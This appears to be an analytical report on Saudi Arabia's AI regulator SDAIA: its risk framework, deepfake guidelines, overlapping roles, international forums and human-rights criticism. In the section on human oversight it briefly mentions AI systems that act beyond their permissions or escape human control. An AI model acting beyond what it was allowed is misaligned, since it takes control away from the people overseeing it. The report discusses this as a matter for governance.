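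SDAIA's worked example shows how broad the medium level is. In it, a government agency uses a large language model to help staff write memos, meeting summaries and first drafts of reports. A person reviews every output, the system runs on internal or approved government infrastructure, and staff may enter only non-sensitive, unclassified information. SDAIA identifies eight risks and rates all of them medium. These risks therefore get the same label as a 0.9% chance of disaster, and a manager who sorted risks by score might well address them first.

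The framework still gives organisations a method that the ethics principles lacked. SDAIA has begun to teach it, at a forum for more than 150 specialists from 45 public and private entities, according to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Gowling WLG expects the framework to influence future decisions on enforcement and liability. If it does, an organisation that has never scored its risks might find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

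### Guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video. Zeitlin, a legal commentator, explained in Arab News' *Can Saudi Arabia outsmart AI deepfakes and set a global standard?* that SDAIA's guidelines on it are mainly for government use. CMS lists their main themes as transparency, accountability, privacy, human oversight and risk management. Chambers highlights the advice to tell people when they are dealing with AI. In practice, an official who drafts a letter with a chatbot should keep personal data out of the prompt, check the result and remain responsible for it.

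The guidelines on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, are more detailed. SDAIA opened a consultation on a draft on 18 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on SDAIA Deepfake Guidelines* (2024). Arab News' *SDAIA issues deepfakes guidelines to regulate responsible AI use* (2026) presents the guidelines as new but says its report is based on a document from May 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Fresh Guidelines to Regulate Deepfakes* calls the 2026 text an update, but the advice it describes is the same, so the guidelines probably date from 2025.

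SDAIA names three main threats from deepfakes. Fraudsters can imitate someone the victim trusts, as when an employee of a multinational company transferred a large sum after a video call with a fake executive. People can make sexual or compromising images of others without their consent. Propagandists can show politicians saying things they never said. SDAIA also expects near-perfect voice scams and entirely fake meetings or news broadcasts. It does not treat the technology as harmful in itself, and its examples of good uses include restoring the voices of people with the nerve disease ALS.

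The advice depends on the reader:

- Developers should put unobtrusive digital watermarks in what their tools produce, keep people involved in oversight, and let individuals ask for the removal of their likeness from training data.
- Content creators should get explicit consent before using anyone's likeness, keep records of it, and add visible watermarks that are hard to remove. The 2024 draft came with a sample consent form.
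- Regulators should concentrate on finance, politics and impersonation, and approve deepfake technologies before companies sell them.
- The public should check a message's source and context, look for signs such as odd blinking or badly synchronised lips, and then use detection or provenance tools, which trace where a file came from. Victims should save the evidence and report it to the platform and the authorities.

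The advice about visible flaws will become outdated soonest, since deepfakes keep improving and SDAIA itself predicts near-perfect voices. Checking the source works even against a flawless fake. For example, the employee in the fraud case could have called the executive back on a known number.

Arab News writes that the guidelines "mandate" some of these steps, but their legal force comes from other laws. A photo of an identifiable person is personal data under the PDPL, so a company that uses one in a deepfake without consent may break that law. Zeitlin expected the deepfake paper to have some legal weight and pointed to the media regulator's role in enforcing standards for synthetic content online.

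Alghamdi does not appear to have commented publicly on either set of guidelines. According to Bawaba AI, the head of SDAIA's data management office spoke about the deepfake document and called for a balance between innovation and ethical standards.

### One authority with several roles

SDAIA promotes AI, runs state data systems and regulates both. In June 2026, a month after closing the consultation on the Responsible AI Policy, SDAIA was consulting on an "AI First" policy to increase public bodies' use of AI, as Akhbaar24 reported. A regulator with adoption targets has a reason to be lenient with projects that help it meet them.

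The conflict is sharpest where SDAIA runs the service itself. If data leaked from Nafath, the government login service, SDAIA would have to report the leak to itself. Clyde & Co notes that the committees that review violations sit at SDAIA and follow rules of procedure that SDAIA issued. They could not fine a public body, because Article 36 of the PDPL allows fines only against private individuals and organisations. All 48 decisions of 2025 rest on that article, so they presumably concern the private sector.

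The law also gives the state more freedom to use data, because a public body does not need consent to process data for security purposes or to meet judicial requirements. Security exemptions are common in other countries' privacy laws. They are safer where an independent regulator or court can check how officials use them, but the Saudi regulator reports to the prime minister.

Rights groups worry about what the state might do with this access. In 2022 Human Rights Watch, Access Now and other organisations urged Google to halt a planned cloud region in Saudi Arabia, partly because they feared the authorities could use the data to find and punish critics. Google opened the region the following year. The fear had a basis, since an American jury had also in 2022 convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent, in a case about passing on critics' account details. Neither example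 shows that SDAIA has misused data, but both show why people might want an outside check on a body that holds so much of it.

The closest SDAIA comes to a reply is its description of its own work. It presents the protection of individuals as the main aim of the PDPL, and its ethics principles advise against mass surveillance. The best case for a single authority is practical, because ministries that follow one set of definitions can share data and compare risks more easily. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Builds Regulatory Environment for Data, AI to Promote Responsible Use* describes SDAIA's rules as a national reference. A body that builds systems also has engineers who understand how those systems fail, and such engineers are scarce. SDAIA checks other public bodies using an index of how well they manage data. It is not the only regulator, as the National Cybersecurity Authority consulted on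 its own draft *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026) until August 2026.

These are good reasons to have common rules and a strong technical agency, but weaker reasons to let that agency judge its own systems, since a separate regulator could apply the same rules and borrow the same experts. According to Chambers, SDAIA was to supervise the PDPL for at least two years, after which the government would consider transferring that role. That period has passed, but the intended successor, the National Data Management Office, is part of SDAIA.

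## What Alghamdi says abroad and at Riyadh's AI forums

Alghamdi gave one of his fullest accounts of AI risk on 14 September 2026, at a press briefing in Riyadh for UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, he said AI systems were getting better at processing huge amounts of data and at making decisions with a speed and efficiency that people may struggle to match. He said that if innovation kept accelerating without suitable rules, people might hand these systems consequential decisions without enough oversight. He stressed that the aim was to match innovation with governance that preserves the human role, not to slow innovation down.

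The next day he spoke at the opening ceremony about what governments should do. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to share common principles but fit their policies to their own priorities and cultures. According to Xinhua's Arabic service, he also said that worries about the fast development of advanced AI called for risk management tools, capable institutions and policies that are *qabila lil-tanfidh*. The phrase can mean either "enforceable" or just "possible to carry out", and the difference matters because his regulator's own ethics principles carry no penalty. As examples of Saudi practice, he listed the privacy law, the ethics principles, the new risk framework and SDAIA's ethics badges.

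The Al-Eqtisadiah and Xinhua reports of these two days include nothing from him on military AI, catastrophic accidents or systems that escape human control. He may have discussed these subjects at other times, since these are only two appearances in seven years in office. Another speaker at the opening, Tomas Lamanauskas, came closer to them. Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, spoke of growing concern about AI safety and about oversight of AI's increasing capabilities.

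### What a human role requires

A person can have a role in an automated decision by approving it before it takes effect, by watching the system and stepping in when something looks wrong, or by hearing complaints afterwards. Alghamdi did not say which he meant, and his own point about speed makes the choice difficult.

Suppose a welfare agency's system decides 10,000 claims a day. An official who spent five minutes on each claim would check 96 in an eight-hour day, so the agency would need about 104 officials to check them all. That would remove much of the reason for using the system. With only ten officials, each claim would get about 29 seconds, and most officials would probably just confirm what the system proposed. Their review would then provide very little protection.

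It would be better to give the ten officials the 960 claims a day where a mistake would do the most harm, such as refusals that leave a family without income. They would also need to see the evidence behind each proposal and have the authority to overrule it. So a meaningful human role depends on someone identifying the consequential decisions in advance. SDAIA mostly leaves this to the organisation using the system.

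UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which its member states adopted in 2021, calls for a human to make the final decision when the effects are irreversible or a matter of life and death. SDAIA's ethics principles call for people to oversee such decisions, which is weaker because someone can oversee a system without making the final choice.

Decisions that are easy to reverse need less human attention. *Saudi Arabia's AI ambitions put human oversight in focus* (Hussain, 2026) describes Saudi businesses weighing faster automated responses against human judgment in transport and logistics, and mentions ports that use AI to reallocate resources when ships are late. If such a system sends a crane to the wrong berth, a manager can have the crane moved back.

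Alghamdi's reported warning also addresses only the loss of control that comes from delegating decisions. A system that acts beyond its permissions creates a different problem, because nobody chose to delegate anything to it. SDAIA's risk framework includes unintended behaviour among its categories of risk, so the authority is aware of this problem.

His other claim, that governance should keep up with innovation and not slow it, works only if governance can keep up. At the opening ceremony Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, said that "AI is advancing at unprecedented speed, while governance struggles to keep pace". SDAIA's own Responsible AI Policy, for example, is still a draft. While rules are late, a regulator has to either hold back some uses of AI or let them go ahead without adequate rules, and Alghamdi did not say which he would choose. The most sympathetic reading is that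 he would delay particular uses, such as an untested diagnostic system in a hospital, without slowing research in general. But calls for a general slowdown were already in the news. Al-Eqtisadiah's report of the briefing linked to a story about AI leaders who wanted slower development of advanced models, and Alghamdi's claim, as worded, conflicts with their view.

### Common principles and national differences

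The common principles Alghamdi has in mind are those of UNESCO's Recommendation, which 193 states endorsed, according to Okaz. He told the forum that Saudi Arabia's principles were consistent with it. The main concerns in UNA's *UNESCO selects Saudi Arabia to host the most important* (2026), an account from a union of news agencies in Islamic countries, are bias that leads to discrimination, AI safety, and human dignity and rights. The Recommendation is not legally binding.

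It does contain some firm rules, including one against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. SDAIA's own ethics principles include a nearly identical sentence, which SDAIA probably took from there.

Countries have good reasons to carry out the same principle through different policies. A country with a dozen widely spoken languages has to test a public chatbot in more languages than a country with one. A state with few AI engineers may prefer a single regulator to ten.

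The harder cases are those where a national priority changes what a principle protects. For example, a country might make it a crime to criticise the ruler, and its police might use AI to search social media for offenders. If an officer reviewed every post before an arrest, the error rate were the same for men and women, and the law authorised the search, the police could say that they had kept a human role and followed national priorities. The system would still help to imprison people for their opinions. The rule against mass surveillance would prohibit it only if that rule were among the common principles that no country may adjust. In his reported remarks, Alghamdi does not specify which principles are fixed in this way, so countries could end up sharing little more than the principles' names.

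In its main report of the briefing, Al-Eqtisadiah listed respect for customs and beliefs among the seven Saudi principles and left out transparency and reliability. This differs from SDAIA's published list, and the paper gave most of the correct names in its other report that day. The paper does not attribute the list to Alghamdi, so the mistake may well be the reporters'.

### The Global AI Summits and the Riyadh Charter

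SDAIA has held three Global AI Summits in Riyadh. Alghamdi launched the national strategy at the first, in 2020, and SDAIA presented its draft ethics principles at the second, in 2022. The third, in September 2024, focused more on Saudi Arabia's place in international governance. Indiplomacy's *SDAIA spearheads Kingdom's rise in global AI governance bodies* reports that representatives of more than 100 countries attended.

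SDAIA and UNESCO announced a joint initiative on ethical AI at the 2024 summit. Indiplomacy (2024) describes it in terms close to a press release. The partners wanted a framework for judging how ethically mature an AI system is, as well as more research and cooperation between countries. They spoke of a global benchmark but announced no criteria or deadline for one.

They also presented a country report on Saudi Arabia that follows UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a tool that helps governments find gaps in their AI laws and policies. Nearly 60 countries were using it at the time. Such a report is useful for finding out whether a country has a privacy law or a body responsible for AI, but much less so for finding out what the police or intelligence services do with the technology, because readiness is about institutions and policies.

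The Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World dates from the same period. SDAIA drew it up with ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO, and the Saudi national commission for education, culture and science. Okaz dates the announcement to between September 2024 and March 2025 and reports that 53 member states approved the charter unanimously. ICESCO calls it a guiding framework, so it gives those governments a shared reference but no new legal duties. Governments agree more easily on guidance than on binding rules, so the vote is better evidence that Saudi Arabia can bring states together than that those states have changed how they use AI.

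SDAIA planned a fourth summit for 15–17 September 2026, under the crown prince's patronage, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia to host fourth Global AI Summit in 2026* (2025). In remarks printed by Okaz, Alghamdi linked the event to Saudi Arabia's ambition to become a global centre for AI and to the good of humanity. On 6 August 2026, SDAIA postponed the summit to 7–9 September 2027, according to Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026). SDAIA said its international partners had asked for more time to discuss the programme because AI was changing quickly.

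UNESCO's ethics forum followed in Riyadh the same week. It is a separate event with a different purpose, but the two are easy to confuse because both were fourth editions and Alghamdi had a leading part in each.

### The UNESCO forum and ICAIRE

The forum began in 2022, and Czechia, Slovenia and Thailand hosted the earlier editions. According to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, it aims to help UNESCO's members put the 2021 Recommendation into practice while protecting human rights and fundamental freedoms.

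Alghamdi said that organisers had invited representatives of 124 countries and that about 60 ministers and heads of delegation attended a closed session on the first day. He said 16,500 people had registered, compared with an early forecast of 1,200. Registration is a poor measure of attendance. Xinhua's Arabic report the next day, which relied on the Saudi Press Agency, still listed 1,200 participants. The programme had more than 100 speakers.

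SDAIA organised the forum with UNESCO and the Riyadh-based International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE). The Saudi cabinet approved the centre in July 2023, and UNESCO recognised it as a Category 2 centre in September 2024, at the third Global AI Summit. A Category 2 centre works under UNESCO's auspices and supports its programmes, but it is not legally part of UNESCO, and UNESCO does not fund its running costs. The status does not make ICAIRE a UN regulator or its publications UN policy.

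ICAIRE's tasks are to raise awareness of AI ethics, advise governments on policy, train people and coordinate research. At the September briefing its acting director-general, Majid al-Shehri, appeared alongside Alghamdi and Regnér. DevelopmentAid describes ICAIRE and SDAIA as representing Saudi Arabia at the forum, which suggests that in practice ICAIRE works as part of the Saudi delegation. This affects whether governments can treat its advice as independent.

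ICAIRE's output is harder to judge than its status. Okaz describes the centre's purpose but does not name a study it has published or a government whose policy it has changed. Helping to run the 2026 forum is a real contribution, but it is different from the research in the centre's name. A fair test over the next few years would be whether ICAIRE publishes work that other researchers use, including work critical of its host.

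### GPAI and the United Nations

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Alghamdi announced that Saudi Arabia had joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). The partnership has more than 40 members and operates at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Indiplomacy, citing the Saudi Press Agency, reports that Saudi Arabia was the first Arab country to join. Alghamdi said that joining "underscores the Kingdom's leadership in fostering the responsible and reliable use of AI".

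Membership lets Saudi officials join discussions with most major AI policymakers. It involves no outside inspection of Saudi systems, so it is weak evidence of the leadership Alghamdi claimed. He also told the agency that Saudi Arabia, with more than 60 entries, ranked third in the world for contributions to the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a public database of national policies. A government can rise in that ranking by submitting many policies, whether or not anyone follows them.

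In April 2026, SDAIA presented its approach to regulation to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in Geneva. Saudi Arabia planned to send a ministerial delegation there in July for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The communications ministry (MCIT) announced the delegation in *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026), so Alghamdi is not the only official who represents the country on AI governance.

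The most detailed Saudi proposals date from December 2024, when Riyadh hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting of governments, companies and campaigners. Saudi Arabia opened it with the Riyadh AI Declaration. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia calls for humanitarian AI after tightening screws on rights protesters* reports that the declaration called for a global agreement on accountable, transparent and fair AI, and for equal distribution of data, computing power and algorithms among countries. It also called for action against AI-made disinformation and protection against "unauthorised surveillance".

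A ban on unauthorised surveillance still allows any surveillance that a government authorises, so it is weaker than the rule in UNESCO's Recommendation and in SDAIA's own principles.

The declaration's most unusual proposal was a worldwide system of digital identity at the core of AI. Such a system could help against disinformation by making it harder for one person to run thousands of fake accounts. But if governments could trace each account to a real person, they could also find anonymous critics more easily. Whether the system protected people would depend on who held the records and when officials could open them.

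A UN spokeswoman told Computer Weekly that Saudi Arabia had not tried to win other countries' support for the declaration at the UN, and that the secretary-general did not intend to back it. The declaration therefore states the Saudi position and is not an international agreement. It is also not evidence of Alghamdi's own views. The Internet Governance Forum's speaker profile, *H.E. Mr. Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi*, contains no speech and does not connect him with the declaration.

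### Criticism of Riyadh as host

Rights groups objected to holding the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh because Saudi Arabia imprisons people for what they write online. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, ranked the country eighth-worst for internet freedom among the 72 it studied. It accused Saudi Arabia of using the forum to "sanitise its track record", and authoritarian governments in general of using such positions to bring international rules closer to their own views. Duaa Dhainy of the European Saudi Organisation for Human Rights told Computer Weekly that "Saudi Arabia uses technology to maintain power, not to benefit humanity". She feared the state would use AI to pursue human rights defenders.

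Campaigners gave examples from the meeting itself. Dana Ahmed, a researcher at Amnesty International, said someone had confiscated leaflets about Manahel al-Otaibi from Amnesty's stand. A Saudi court had sentenced al-Otaibi to 11 years in prison after she tweeted about women's rights and posted photos of herself without traditional dress. Lina al-Hathloul of the Saudi rights group ALQST spoke by video because she feared arrest if she came in person. The UN later removed the recording of her session, and she believed it had done so under Saudi pressure.

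The UN Secretariat denied this. It said it had removed the video because it broke a rule against personal attacks, and that it did not manage its records on the advice of host governments. It defended the choice of Riyadh, saying that a global consensus based on human rights required constructive dialogue "with all countries". Saudi authorities declined to comment to Computer Weekly.

These critics were speaking about the 2024 meeting, but their argument about image applies at least as well to UNESCO's 2026 forum, which Saudi officials openly treated as a sign of prestige. The cabinet said in August that hosting it reflected the kingdom's advanced standing in international dialogue on new technologies, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. The culture minister, Prince Bader bin Abdullah, made much the same point in Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia's Global Standing, Culture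 Minister Says* (2026). UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Anany, welcomed the kingdom's efforts on ethical AI, according to Ajel News' *UNESCO chief praises Saudi partnership, welcomes efforts on ethical AI* (2026). Most host governments enjoy this kind of attention, but Saudi Arabia has a poor record on the subject of the conference it hosted.

The evidence is weaker for Freedom House's other charge, that Saudi Arabia is shaping international rules in its favor. The Riyadh Charter is guidance, the AI Declaration has no UN backing, and Saudi Arabia joined GPAI after other governments had set it up.

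Holding the meeting in Riyadh also had some benefits for the critics. Campaigners discussed state abuses in a country where some of them had not set foot for a decade, and al-Hathloul said the meeting had let her speak in Saudi Arabia, if only by video link, for the first time since 2018. The UN's argument for dialogue is a good reason to invite Saudi officials to any meeting about AI, but a weaker reason to hold this one in Riyadh, since the officials could have travelled to Geneva, where al-Hathloul could have attended in person.
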